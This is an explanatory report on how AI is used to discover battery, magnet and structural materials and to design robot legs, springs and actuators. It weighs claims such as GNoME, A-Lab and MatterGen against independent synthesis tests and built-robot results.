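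DeepMind had presented GNoME's ability to find crystals with five or six elements as a strength. Ekin Dogus Cubuk of DeepMind told reporters that it could do this even though its training crystals had no more than four, according to Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023). But the more elements a crystal has, the more chances there are for two of them to share positions.

Google DeepMind (2024) later reported, in slides for an industry conference, that laboratories had already made 736 of GNoME's structures and that chemists had used its predictions to help them synthesise new chlorides. The 736 are about 0.2% of the stable list. Nobody has tried to make most of the others, so this share isn't a success rate, but the 736 show that some predictions were right.

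### Berkeley's robot chemist

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is an automated lab that tries to make predicted materials. Software chooses the recipes, and robots mix powders, bake them and measure how the product scatters X-rays. In November 2023 its creators reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two-thirds were probably known disordered compounds that the software had misidentified as new ordered ones. The software also fit some patterns poorly, and mixtures of known compounds explained other patterns better. X-rays alone may not show whether a compound is ordered, because elements with similar numbers of electrons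 scatter them almost identically.

The A-Lab team conceded part of this in *Author Correction* (2026), published in *Nature*. The team had used "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. It checked the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. It also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

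The corrected version of Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, therefore reports 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. It counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, so it doesn't contradict Leeman and colleagues' main point about novelty. (One summary line on the online copy still gives 41 novel compounds from 58.)

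A-Lab's results are still good evidence that a robot can make powders from a list. Only 30% of its 353 recipes worked, and it usually succeeded by trying several for each target. Eleven of the 17 clear failures involved reactions that were too slow. Two more targets formed when people reground those samples and heated them to higher temperatures, but A-Lab's software couldn't yet select those steps.

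### Microsoft's test compound

In January 2025, MatterGen's creators reported a laboratory test of one material the program had proposed for its high stiffness, an ordered oxide of tantalum and chromium (TaCr₂O₆). They reported making a disordered version with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 169 gigapascals.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that this material was already known. It has the same structure as a tantalum-chromium oxide first reported in 1971, which was in the database Microsoft used to check for novelty. Microsoft's X-ray fit also assumed that the atoms don't vibrate at all, which is physically impossible. A fit with realistic vibrations suggests that the metal atoms in the sample were 43% tantalum and 57% chromium. The known compound has equal amounts of the two metals, while MatterGen had proposed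 twice as much chromium as tantalum. Juelsholt cautions that the new figures could also be wrong, because the published data lack details of the instrument.

MatterGen's creators acknowledged the problem of disorder in their paper. They tried to screen for it by matching ordered structures with disordered ones, according to *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), but the check missed this case. Juelsholt didn't contact them before publishing, and accepts that the exact composition MatterGen proposed had never appeared in print. Apart from some disordered iron oxides, Juelsholt could not match any of MatterGen's other public proposals to a reported compound.

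Whether a new ratio of the same metals counts as a new material is partly a matter of definition. The case that the AI's material is useful is weaker. Its bulk modulus, the property it was designed for, is slightly worse than the older compound's 181 gigapascals.

### A battery material and a disowned paper

In January 2024, Microsoft and PNNL announced a solid electrolyte they found by computer. They narrowed about 32 million candidates to 18 in roughly 80 hours of computing, and PNNL then made the most promising ones. The material uses sodium in place of some of the lithium, and Microsoft and PNNL said it could cut lithium use by up to 70%.

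The team measured the structure and conductivity of its samples and built a working prototype battery. Most AI-proposed crystals have not got that far, but these are early tests. A robot's battery also needs a high discharge rate and a long cycle life. Using less lithium would not in itself make a robot run longer, and sodium atoms are more than three times as heavy as lithium atoms.

The best-known figure for how much AI speeds up materials research is unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed that scientists at a large American company discovered 44% more materials when they used AI. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

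Prein and colleagues also report a 44% success rate, meaning that 7 of 16 samples contained the intended compound. This is unrelated to the 44% in the MIT paper, so a "44%" quoted without a source could come from either paper.

### What happens when chemists test a list

Prein and colleagues, from the French company Altrove and the Technical University of Munich, trained a model to predict which crystals a laboratory could make. The model uses both ingredients and structure, because none of the nine targets selected with an earlier, ingredients-only version formed. The team filtered 4.4 million calculated crystals, tried to make 24 and finished the experiments in three days. Eight samples stuck to their containers, and seven of the remaining 16 were successes. Most of the seven were already known, although the database had labelled several as purely theoretical.

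The most useful check so far is *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026), by University of Florida physicists with no stake in the databases they tested. They chose 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, and kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week to give the atoms time to settle into an ordered structure.

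Eight samples formed the predicted structure or a close alternative, but a later literature search showed that chemists had already reported three of them. By the team's strictest standard, only three samples were successes. Ten others formed disordered structures related to the predicted crystals, and most of the rest separated into several compounds. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

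Di Gianluca and colleagues also collected earlier tests. In one, Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all previously unreported. In another, Narayan and colleagues made none of 15.

| Test | Compounds tested | Successes | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | Predicted structure, never reported before |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | A predicted compound |
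| Szymanski and colleagues, corrected | 57 | 36 | Target or a partly disordered version, new to the platform |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | Target structure, even if already known |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 3 | Predicted structure, never reported before |

Gautier and colleagues probably did so well because they kept to one family of compounds that chemists understand. Their purest products also had predicted stability margins of at least 130 meV per atom, about five times the typical margin of the eight compounds that formed in Florida.

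The Florida results suggest an easy way to filter candidates before trying to make them. Eleven of the 34 targets lay below the hull in one database, had a low estimated chance of disorder and would not fall apart when their atoms vibrated. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers found this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other compounds. Newer generators may also avoid some of these failures. *Dis-GEN* (2025), for example, was trained on experimental crystals and can propose structures in which elements share positions.

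None of this work tests whether the materials are useful, and a compound that can be made may still be useless in a robot. The Florida team's three new compounds are GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, and TiPt₅Si is about 93% platinum by weight. The team chose its targets to see whether they would form, so the high platinum content isn't a failure on its part.

### How fast is discovery on its own?

Making the candidates now takes far longer than proposing them. A-Lab tried to make 57 target materials in 17 days, or about 3.4 a day. At that pace, it would need about 310 years to try all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals. A hundred such laboratories could do it in about three years, but someone would still have to measure the properties of the resulting powders.

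Identifying a material that a robot has made can take longer than making it. The argument over what A-Lab made in 17 days of experiments lasted more than two years. AI might speed up identification too. Di Gianluca and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to write analysis code, fit X-ray patterns and search the literature, while people made the final choice of structure.

AI may find useful materials sooner by searching compounds that chemists already know. Cheetham and Seshadri argue that most breakthroughs in materials, including lithium-ion batteries, came from exploring known compounds. The University of Chicago search in the previous section took this approach, drawing its solvents from public databases.

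## What has AI found for magnets, alloys, gears and robot skin?

AI-guided searches have produced long lists of possible magnets, a few laboratory samples and some lightweight structures with better shapes. The new magnet closest to use in robots is iron nitride. Researchers have known about this compound for decades, but it is not yet in full-scale production. One AI-designed carbon structure is more than twice as strong as the ordinary version, but the largest piece made so far is smaller than a peppercorn.

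Magnets affect how much torque a motor produces per amp of current. Alloys and composites affect how much the frame weighs, gear surfaces and lubricants affect how soon a joint wears loose, and skin affects how well a hand detects an object slipping.

### How to judge a magnet

Engineers compare magnets by four measures:

- Remanence is the field a magnet keeps after the field that magnetised it has gone, in tesla.
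- Coercivity is the opposing field that would demagnetise it, in kiloamperes per metre (kA/m).
- Energy product shows how much magnetic energy a given volume can supply, usually in megagauss-oersteds (MGOe).
- The Curie temperature is the point at which the material stops being a permanent magnet.

A motor's magnets need both high remanence and high coercivity. For a given motor shape, torque per amp is roughly proportional to remanence. Coercivity helps the magnets resist being demagnetized by the field of the motor's own coils, which is strongest when a robot draws a burst of current to catch itself.

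Neodymium magnets are hard to beat because they do well on both. SMM's *Zhong Ke San Huan Develops World's Highest Coercivity Ultra-High Performance NdFeB Magnet* (2026) reports a remanence of 1.53 tesla, a coercivity of about 1,420 kA/m and an energy product of 56.8 MGOe. Remanence sets a ceiling on the energy product:

maximum energy product = remanence² ÷ (4 × μ₀)

Here μ₀ is the magnetic constant, 4π × 10⁻⁷. This magnet's remanence limits its energy product to about 467 kilojoules per cubic metre, or 58.7 MGOe, and the magnet already reaches 97% of that limit.

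The main weakness of neodymium magnets is heat. *On the Design of a Thermo-Magnetically Activated Piezoelectric Micro-Energy Generator* gives their Curie temperature as 310 °C, but they become easier to demagnetise well below that temperature. A common grade loses about 6.5 kA/m of coercivity per degree, according to *Environment-friendly bulk Fe16N2 permanent magnet*, a review of iron nitride. At that rate, warming Zhong Ke San Huan's magnet by 100 degrees would remove almost half its coercivity.

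Manufacturers often add heavy rare earths such as dysprosium to keep coercivity high in hot motors. The Japanese company Proterial has made a neodymium magnet without them that works at 100 °C or above, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Proterial develops heavy rare earth free neo sintered magnet for EV motors*. It has a remanence of 1.42 tesla and a coercivity of at least 1,830 kA/m, and the company planned to offer pre-production samples from April 2026. Any new magnet material therefore has to catch up with neodymium magnets that are still improving.

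### What the computer searches have found

Researchers at the University of New Hampshire used a language model to read scientific papers and collect measurements of magnetic materials. *The Northeast Materials Database for Magnetic Materials* (2024) describes the resulting database, which has 67,573 entries, and the models the team trained on it. The models sorted materials into ferromagnets, antiferromagnets and non-magnetic materials with 90% accuracy. (The magnetism of neighbouring atoms cancels out in an antiferromagnet, so it can't serve as a motor's permanent magnet.)

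The team then screened the Materials Project database and found 25 ferromagnets with predicted Curie temperatures above 500 kelvin, or 227 °C. The university press release *UNH Researchers Harness AI to Discover Magnetic Materials* (Potier, 2025) describes them as compounds that "remain magnetic even at high temperatures", but the Curie temperatures are predictions, and the model's average error is 56 degrees. A compound at the 227 °C threshold would lose its magnetism at a temperature 83 degrees lower than a neodymium magnet would.

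A good permanent magnet needs a high Curie temperature and high coercivity, which is resistance to having its magnetisation reversed. A program can estimate the Curie temperature fairly well because it depends mostly on which atoms a compound contains and how they are arranged. Coercivity also depends on the size of the material's grains and the boundaries between them. These change with how the manufacturer grinds, presses and heats the material, so two samples with the same formula can have very different coercivities.

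*Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* (2026) used the New Hampshire database to search for soft magnetic alloys, the easily magnetised materials in a motor's core, which should have low coercivity. Only 1,736 records, less than 3% of the database, suited the search and included both Curie temperature and coercivity. The training file left out grain structure, heat treatment and measurement temperature, so a model trained on it can't learn why the same alloy behaves differently after different processing.

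The London start-up Materials Nexus has made samples of MagNex, a permanent magnet without rare earths. It announced the magnet in June 2024, after its software had analysed more than 100 million combinations of materials, according to The Next Web's *UK startup uses AI to discover new rare earth-free magnet for EVs* (2024). The company says development took three months and the materials cost a fifth as much as those in rare-earth magnets, according to *AI helps quickly develop rare earth-free permanent magnet*.

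University of Sheffield's *Collaboration rapidly develops rare-earth-free materials* describes a year-long follow-up project called DREAM. Every three months, the software produced a shortlist of alloys, which the university made and measured, and the results guided the next shortlist. In the project's final three months, the partners 3D-printed a small demonstration piece from the leading candidate. They say this approach can cut about five years of research and development to one, but they still have to scale up the alloy.

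The university's account doesn't give the remanence, coercivity or energy product of any of the alloys, so we can't use it to compare them with neodymium magnets. Raw material prices aren't enough to judge the alloys by, because a cheap but weak magnet could make the whole robot more expensive if it then needs a heavier motor and a bigger battery.

Ames National Laboratory's *Researchers use AI to find new magnetic materials without critical elements* reports that a machine-learning model correctly predicted the Curie temperatures of alloys that the laboratory then made from cerium (a relatively abundant rare earth), zirconium and iron. *Novomag magnetic materials database* (2025) lists more than 300 iron-based magnets without rare earths that its creators found with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates. NIST, the American standards agency,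 describes a university team that predicted and then made several cobalt nitride compounds with high Curie temperatures. Their magnetisation strongly favours one direction, which a permanent magnet needs for high coercivity. These compounds are laboratory samples, and none of the three sources reports a working motor.

### Iron nitride's long road to a factory

Iron nitride (Fe₁₆N₂) contains only iron and nitrogen. According to *Environment-friendly bulk Fe16N2 permanent magnet*, it produces a field of 2.9 tesla if all its atoms line up magnetically. That is almost twice the remanence of Zhong Ke San Huan's magnet. Its coercivity also barely changes between 27 and 152 °C. But the review considers it suitable for uses below 150 °C that don't require high coercivity, which a heavily loaded robot joint may well need.

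Niron Magnetics, an American company, is trying to turn the compound into a commercial magnet. In a 2024 slide presentation, it reported a remanence of 1 tesla and an energy product of 10 MGOe for its best laboratory magnets. A magnet with that remanence could reach 25 MGOe if its coercivity were high enough. If Niron's two figures come from the same magnet, it reaches only 40% of that limit, which suggests that its coercivity is too low. Zhong Ke San Huan's neodymium magnet has more than five times the energy product of Niron's best.

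Replacing a 1.42-tesla magnet with a 1-tesla one in the same motor would require about 42% more current for the same torque, which would double the heat in the coils. Designers can partly compensate with larger magnets or a different motor layout, but these may add weight. Niron told Adamas Intelligence, a market research firm, in an earlier interview that it was aiming for a second-generation magnet with a remanence of 1.5 tesla in 2023, but the 2024 slides still showed 1 tesla.

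Making the magnets in bulk has taken much longer than three months. According to Niron Magnetics' timeline, a US government agency funded the original research at the University of Minnesota in 2011, and Niron began as a spin-out in 2013. According to MPR News' *Niron breaks ground on Sartell plant to produce magnets* (2025), the process makes iron nitride powder from an iron salt left over from steelmaking and nitrogen from ammonia, then shapes the powder into magnets.

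Niron Magnetics opened a commercial pilot plant in Minneapolis in 2024. At the time, it expected its first full-scale factory, in Sartell, Minnesota, to start production in 2026. Argus Media's *Niron secures $150mn loan for RE-free magnet plant* (2026) now gives a start date of early 2027 for the factory, which should make 1,500 tonnes a year. Production would then begin 16 years after the first research grant. An AI program that proposed iron nitride in 2011 would have saved none of that time, because researchers already knew about the compound.

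A much larger factory in Alabama would cost $1.8 billion and make 10,000 tons a year from 2029, according to Plant Services' *Niron Magnetics plans to open rare-earth-free permanent magnet manufacturing plant in Alabama*. Construction is due to begin in 2028.

The first uses are undemanding or still experimental. In its *News & Press*, Niron Magnetics announced loudspeakers with iron nitride magnets in June 2026, and an exhibition of motors for land and missile actuators in October. S&P Global's *CES 2026* describes prototype motors Niron developed with Bimotal for electric vehicles and robot actuators. The companies want to avoid any loss of performance, but a prototype at a trade show doesn't prove that they have.

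| Magnet | Remanence | Coercivity | Energy product | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium, Zhong Ke San Huan | 1.53 T | About 1,420 kA/m | 56.8 MGOe | Announced in April 2026 after official measurements |
| Neodymium without heavy rare earths, Proterial | 1.42 T | At least 1,830 kA/m | – | Pre-production samples |
| Iron nitride, Niron | 1 T | – | 10 MGOe | Pilot plant, with a factory under construction |
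| Materials Nexus alloys | – | – | – | Laboratory samples and a small printed piece |
| New Hampshire's 25 candidates | – | – | – | Computer prediction |

A dash means the source gives no figure. The iron nitride figures are for laboratory magnets, not for those from the pilot plant.

### Better cushions from 25,000 tests

AI has produced clearer gains in designing the shapes of structures. Boston University's self-driving laboratory, MAMA BEAR, prints a small plastic structure, crushes it and measures how much energy it absorbs. Bayesian optimisation then chooses the next shape. The laboratory has tested more than 25,000 shapes, according to Boston University's *A Self-Driving Lab*.

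The aim is to absorb as much energy as possible before the force becomes high enough to damage whatever the structure protects. Snapp, Verdier and colleagues call this energy-absorbing efficiency in *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership* (2024). A perfect cushion would push back with the highest harmless pressure through its whole thickness. In January 2023 the laboratory raised the efficiency record from 71.8% to 75.2%, according to *Boston University KABlab*, a case study by the equipment maker Instron.

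The gain is small in practice:

thickness = energy ÷ (area × highest harmless pressure × efficiency)

If a 35 kg robot falls 60 centimetres, its padding has to absorb about 206 joules. Suppose the robot lands on a pad of 100 square centimetres and its parts can withstand 1 megapascal. The pad would have to be 28.7 millimetres thick at the old record efficiency and 27.4 millimetres at the new one, a saving of only 1.3 millimetres.

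The record-breaking shape is a laboratory sample. To use it in a robot, engineers would still have to show that it works in fast falls and survives repeated knocks, and find a cheap way to make it.

### Carbon as strong as steel, a few milligrams at a time

A team led from the University of Toronto and KAIST used the same kind of algorithm to design lattices of tiny carbon struts for strength (Serles, Yeo and colleagues, 2025, *Ultrahigh Specific Strength by Bayesian Optimization of Carbon Nanolattices*). Ordinary lattices have struts of uniform thickness and tend to break where the struts meet, because stress concentrates there.

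The software represented each strut's outline as a curve set by four movable points. The team first simulated 400 random shapes and scored them on stiffness and low weight. The best was only 7% better than the ordinary lattice. The team then used Bayesian optimisation to choose another 100 shapes to simulate, and the best of those was 42% better.

The team made the lattices by hardening liquid resin point by point with a laser, then heating the plastic to 900 °C in a furnace to turn it into carbon. They crushed four of the optimised designs along with ordinary lattices of the same density. The optimised lattices were up to 118% stronger and 68% stiffer.

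The lattices' strength comes partly from the algorithm and partly from thinner struts. Reducing the struts' thickness from 600 to 300 nanometres made the lattices up to 79% stronger, because thinner struts turned into purer carbon with stronger bonds. With both improvements, the best lattices are as strong in compression as carbon steel but only about as dense as Styrofoam.

Size is the biggest obstacle. The team used 49 laser spots in parallel to print 18.75 million cells in under two days, but the finished piece measured only 14.3 cubic millimetres and weighed about 3 milligrams. It was also weaker for its weight than the small samples. At two days per piece, a single printer would need about 38 years to make 100 cubic centimetres, roughly the volume of a bar of soap.

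These tests measured slow compression, but a robot's shin also has to withstand bending, twisting and sudden impacts. The carbon is brittle, so an overloaded lattice would shatter instead of denting. Even with a weightless frame, the robot would still have to carry its battery and actuators.

### Why gears and skin take longer to test

A laboratory can measure how much energy a printed cushion absorbs by compressing it once, but measuring how fast gear teeth wear may take months. Bayesian optimisation could choose coatings and lubricants much as it chooses electrolytes, with friction as a quick first test. But a laboratory would have to run a gear for about 10,000 hours, or 14 months without a break, to confirm that it lasts five years of eight-hour working days. A heavier load would shorten the test but might cause damage that wouldn't occur in normal use.

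Searches for better robot skin can go faster, at least at first. A machine can press a sample and measure its sensitivity in seconds, so software could compare many soft layers and electrode patterns in a day. Wear takes longer to measure. At one press per second, matching the 450,000 cycles of Honda's hand would take just over five days, enough time for about 70 rounds a year. Drift from humidity and temperature needs separate tests.

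## Can computers design better robot bodies and drives?

Computers can already improve engineers' initial designs for legs, springs and motors. In recent tests on physical machines, optimised designs used 19 to 36% less energy per metre, or jumped 12 to 41% higher, than the baseline designs. Some of those baselines were easy to beat, though, and none of the machines was a humanoid. AI may still save the most time in design, because a new shape in an existing material can go from computer to test in days.

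Engineers use computers for three design tasks. Topology optimisation determines where a single part should be solid or empty. Motor and gearbox optimisation selects the magnets, windings and gear teeth of an actuator. Co-design optimises a robot's body and its control software together.

### Shaping a single part

Topology optimisation divides the space a part may occupy into small cells. The software simulates the part, calculates how a little more or less material in each cell would change the result, adjusts the cells accordingly and repeats the process. For a robot's shin, the goal might be the stiffest shape that weighs 300 grams.

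The same method can shape a whole soft robot. In *Computational synthesis of locomotive soft robots by topology optimization*, the starting shape inflated and deflated evenly, so it did not travel. During optimisation, leg-like structures formed at the front and underneath, and the simulated robot began to move forward. The distance it covered rose fastest in the first 50 rounds. From round 150 to round 339, the software mainly turned half-solid cells into solid or empty ones.

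Each round of optimisation needs a new simulation, so researchers train models that let them skip some simulations. *A surrogate model for topology optimisation of elastic structures via parametric autoencoders* (2025) describes a model that predicts a rough shape for a new case. The model can't resolve fine details, so a conventional optimiser then refines the shape.

### Why co-design takes so much computing

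The best stride for a robot depends on its legs, and the best legs depend on the stride. Co-design therefore puts one search inside another:

lowest cost = minimum over bodies of (minimum over controllers of cost)

A design program might try to minimise the energy a robot uses per metre. Its outer loop changes the body, and its inner loop trains a controller for each new body, usually by trial and error in simulation.

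Training a controller for each candidate body makes the search slow. *SurGE* (Zhuang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tried 16 bodies in each of 50 rounds, or 800 in all. In *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (Boekel, Ding and Della Santina, 2026), training a controller took between 15 minutes and two hours on a desktop graphics card. At that rate, training a separate controller for each of 800 bodies would take between 8 and 67 days.

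Both teams avoided this by training a single controller on thousands of simulated robots with different bodies, giving it each body's dimensions as an input. The outer loop could then try new bodies without retraining the controller, and Zhuang and colleagues' search took about a minute. But the search finds the best body for that one controller, and a different controller might do better with a different body.

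### Evolved machines and a robot designed in seconds

In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) had software design machines from bars, motors and artificial neurons. The software started with 200 empty designs, made random changes, and favoured the machines that moved farthest. After 300 to 600 generations and about 100,000 simulated tests, a 3D printer made three of the winning designs in 12 to 22 hours each, and people snapped in the motors.

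One machine travelled 38.5 centimetres in simulation and 38.4 in reality, after a correction for its smaller size. The other two travelled 59.6 and 85.1 centimetres in simulation but only 22.5 and 23.4 in reality, because their limbs slipped more than the simulator predicted. The machine that went farthest in simulation lost the most distance in reality. This is a general risk of automatic design, because a search through 100,000 candidates will also find the ones that benefit from the simulator's mistakes.

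RoboGrammar (2020) designed robots for particular terrain using a graph grammar, a set of rules for how parts may connect. *Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the methods for virtual robots, so RoboGrammar's results don't show how well such bodies would walk as physical robots.

Matthews and colleagues replaced random design changes with calculated ones. Their simulator tracks how each piece of the body affects the robot's speed, so the software can improve all the pieces at once. The software started with a random shape with 64 holes and 64 muscles, and produced a legged robot in ten attempts, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop. The simulated robot moved at 0.5 body lengths per second, and 100 runs from different starting shapes averaged 0.45.

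The team then cast the design in silicone, 5 centimetres wide, with air supplied through a tube. The silicone and glue took more than two and a half hours to set, over 300 times as long as the design had taken. The researchers coated the robot and the floor in cornstarch to match the simulated friction, and added rails because small differences between the robot's two halves made it veer. The robot moved significantly farther than a built copy of the random starting shape, but this is a weak comparison because that copy barely moved. Matthews and colleagues caution that their method may not readily extend to the metals and rotating motors that humanoids are made of.

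### Better legs and springs

Boekel and colleagues built Dogger, a 6.5 kg four-legged robot with 3D-printed legs. A spring at each knee carries part of the load, so the motor needs less current. The software could change the lengths of the three leg segments by up to 30%, along with the spring's stiffness and the angle at which it starts to pull. It used Bayesian optimisation, the method many self-driving laboratories use, to choose which bodies to try.

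On an inspection route that included walking and standing, the best design cut energy per metre by 12.6% in simulation and 18.6% on the built robot. For carrying a 2 kg load in various directions, the savings were 34.0% in simulation and 35.7% on the built robot. About half the robot's energy went to electronics, whose use no leg design could change, so an 18.6% saving overall means the motors used roughly 37% less energy.

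A robot that uses 35.7% less energy per metre can walk about 56% farther on the same battery. Replacing 250 Wh/kg cells with the same weight of 390 Wh/kg cells would have the same effect, but the energy saving doesn't require a new battery chemistry to be manufactured first.

However, the baseline had medium-length legs and disconnected springs. In simulation, adding well-chosen springs to the medium-length legs saved 7.3% on the inspection route and 16.3% with the load. So part of the gain came from using springs at all, which an engineer might have done without AI. The legs designed for carrying loads also saved 13.5% on the inspection route, so a robot that does both jobs could use the same legs.

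Zhuang and colleagues optimised the knee spring of a one-legged hopping robot. Their score, where lower is better, combines motor heat with errors in height and speed. It fell by 28.1% in simulation and 37.7% on the built robot.

The paper describes the starting design as hand-tuned, but its spring was the stiffest the search allowed and its engagement length was the shortest, which left a lot of room for improvement. The fifth-round design already achieved 94% of the final gain on the built robot.

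### Designing motors and gears together

Engineers usually simulate a motor by dividing it into many small elements and calculating the magnetic field in each. This is accurate but too slow to repeat for every candidate design in a large search. A surrogate model is a faster substitute trained on a limited number of these simulations. *Learning electromagnetic fields based on finite element basis functions* (2025) describes a neural network that was trained on an ordinary laptop, using 1,024 examples, to predict a motor's magnetic field.

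*Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (Huang, Dong and Zhao, 2026) uses simpler surrogates to design a motor, its planetary gearbox and its control for a jumping leg. The researchers sampled 1,000 designs for each of seven motor layouts and fitted formulas to the results. In 200 new cases for one layout, the formulas accounted for 97 to 99.9% of the variation in properties such as torque and efficiency. The researchers then searched 1,488 candidates for each combination of layout and gearbox type, and optimised the leg's movement separately for each candidate.

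The actuator they built is 18.6% lighter than a widely used commercial one, and its rated torque density, 35.7 newton-metres per kilogram, is about 60% higher. But the leg jumped only 12.0% higher with it. Rated torque matters less in a jump because a jump is brief and its height also depends on the motor's speed and the weight of the rest of the leg.

The lower weight could matter more for a humanoid. If actuators make up 56% of a robot's weight, making them all 18.6% lighter would cut the total by about 10%, and designers could then use a smaller battery and frame. This assumes the same saving is possible in every joint, which nobody has shown.

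Huang and colleagues also simulated the Unitree G1 to find the torque and speed its hips and knees need. Jumping took up to 139 newton-metres, climbing stairs 109 and fast walking 103, but fast walking required higher joint speeds than climbing stairs. An actuator optimised for one of these movements may therefore be a poor choice for another.

*Evolutionary Continuous Adaptive RL-Powered Co-Design for Humanoid Chin-Up Performance* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which software chose new gearing for a humanoid called RH5 so that it could do chin-ups. The software reduced the distance the knee's screw advances per turn from 10 millimetres to 2.85. With the same motor, the knee would push about 3.5 times as hard, ignoring friction, but move 3.5 times more slowly. The robot might then do more chin-ups but fall over more often, because it couldn't step quickly enough to catch itself.

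Other programs automate the drawing work. Singh, Kapa and colleagues (2025), in *COMPAct*, optimise four types of planetary gearbox for a given motor and generate 3D-printable computer models. They built two types of actuator and measured their efficiency, play and stiffness. *Comparison between External and Internal Single Stage Planetary gearbox actuators* describes the output of a similar tool as only a preliminary design for a person to refine before manufacturing. *The CREATOR Project* (2026) covers topology optimisation for electric machines that accounts for magnetic performance and heat, with constraints on strength and manufacturability.

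### Bodies from generative models

In *Generative-AI-Driven Jumping Robot Design Using Diffusion Models*, Kim, Wang and Rus designed a jumping robot by hand and used a diffusion model to reshape only its links and foot. The model turns random noise into a shape step by step. In each round of link optimisation, they generated 500 shapes, simulated them, and adjusted the model's input so that it produced more shapes like the best 12. They rejected links that were too thin to print reliably.

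The new links raised the jump height from 0.74 to 1.19 metres in simulation (61%) and from 0.39 to 0.55 metres in the built robot (41%). The baseline was the team's own robot, inspired by earlier jumpers, though the paper's abstract calls it a state-of-the-art design. MIT's *Using generative AI to help robots jump higher and land safely* presents the work as a way to improve designs that people have drafted.

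With a redesigned foot, the robot landed safely in 22 of 25 jumps, compared with one of 25 with the original foot. The new foot was heavier, though, and with both it and the new links, the robot jumped 0.42 metres, only about 8% higher than the original robot. The motor sat beside the robot and pulled on a cable, so a version that carried its own motor and battery would jump lower.

Language models can propose bodies too. In *Debate2Create* (2025), one AI agent edits the body while another criticises it and writes the reward, the scoring rule from which the controller learns. Repeated debate improved results by 18 to 35% over a single attempt. But the new rewards also improved four of five tasks with the standard bodies, so some of the benefit comes from better training. *RoboMoRe* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also revises body and reward together, and reports that its designs significantly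 outperform human-engineered ones in eight tasks.

*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) describes software that checks AI-generated robot bodies for mechanical faults before anyone builds them. The researchers printed and assembled one of these bodies, an eight-joint robot called Gorilla. Using controllers trained in simulation, it walked on its hands and feet and waved. The researchers didn't compare Gorilla with a robot designed by people, so their test doesn't show whether the generated body is better.

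### What the simulator leaves out

| Built robot | Baseline | Gain in simulation | Gain when built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping robot, Kim and colleagues | The team's own hand-designed links | 61% higher jump | 41% higher jump |
| Dogger, inspection | Medium legs, springs disconnected | 12.6% less energy per metre | 18.6% less |
| Dogger, 2 kg load | Medium legs, springs disconnected | 34.0% less energy per metre | 35.7% less |
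| One-legged hopper, Zhuang and colleagues | Hand-tuned spring | 28.1% lower score | 37.7% lower score |

Gains don't always shrink on a real robot. The hopper's gain was larger in reality than in simulation because its starting design did much worse in reality (44.7 against 38.4), while the final design did almost equally well in both. Boekel and colleagues trained their controller with random changes in weight, friction and motor response, using ranges based on tests of the real robot. This makes a design less likely to depend on one exact simulated value.

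Absolute performance can still fall far below what was simulated. Kim and colleagues' jumpers reached only 44 to 53% of their simulated heights. The simulation ignored the bending of their lower links during take-off, although this may have helped the jumpers by storing energy. Surrogate models add further errors. *Generalized Task-Driven Design of Soft Robots via Reduced-Order FEM-based Surrogate Modeling* (2026) warns that neural networks can behave less predictably just outside the range of their training data. Optimisers often choose designs near the edges of that range, so Huang and colleagues checked their chosen motor again before making it.

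Castings and printed joints also vary from one part to the next, so a design that works only at its exact dimensions will fail in production. Kim and colleagues accounted for this by simulating each foot in seven conditions, including some with uneven weight or slightly misplaced cables.

Some optimised parts aren't for sale. The original RH5 screws advance 1, 2, 5 or 10 millimetres per turn, which are common catalogue sizes. A screw that advances 2.85 millimetres would probably need a special order and precision grinding machines, which are already scarce. Huang and colleagues restricted their search to standard wire sizes and whole numbers of gear teeth, which avoids part of this problem.

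None of the searches that led to these built machines scored designs on price or ease of repair. A program that minimises energy use might choose a different actuator for every joint, and a warehouse with a hundred robots would then need a larger stock of spares. People have to add such goals to the search or design for them separately. Dogger's whole leg can be detached without removing a motor because its designers, not the software, chose to make the legs quick to swap.

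### Is design where AI helps most?

The main argument for design is that results come quickly. If a new leg takes two hours to optimise, a day to print and a day to test, a team could try about 120 versions in 250 working days. By comparison, in the last round of Hong and colleagues' search for battery electrolytes, the average cell took 42 days to fail, which allows about nine rounds a year. Mechanical designers also don't have to invent a material first.

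But an optimiser can soon find most of the improvement available from the choices it is given. Boekel and colleagues compared their method with two others, using the same five dimensions. The three methods picked very different bodies, yet their average energy use differed by less than 4% with the load and by about 17% on the inspection route. An older method that needs no neural network did best on the inspection route. Zhuang and colleagues' improved algorithm beat the standard one by only 0.2% on average, although its results were more consistent. A much smarter algorithm would therefore probably gain little from the same legs and springs. Larger gains would need more freedom to change the body, or better motors and batteries.

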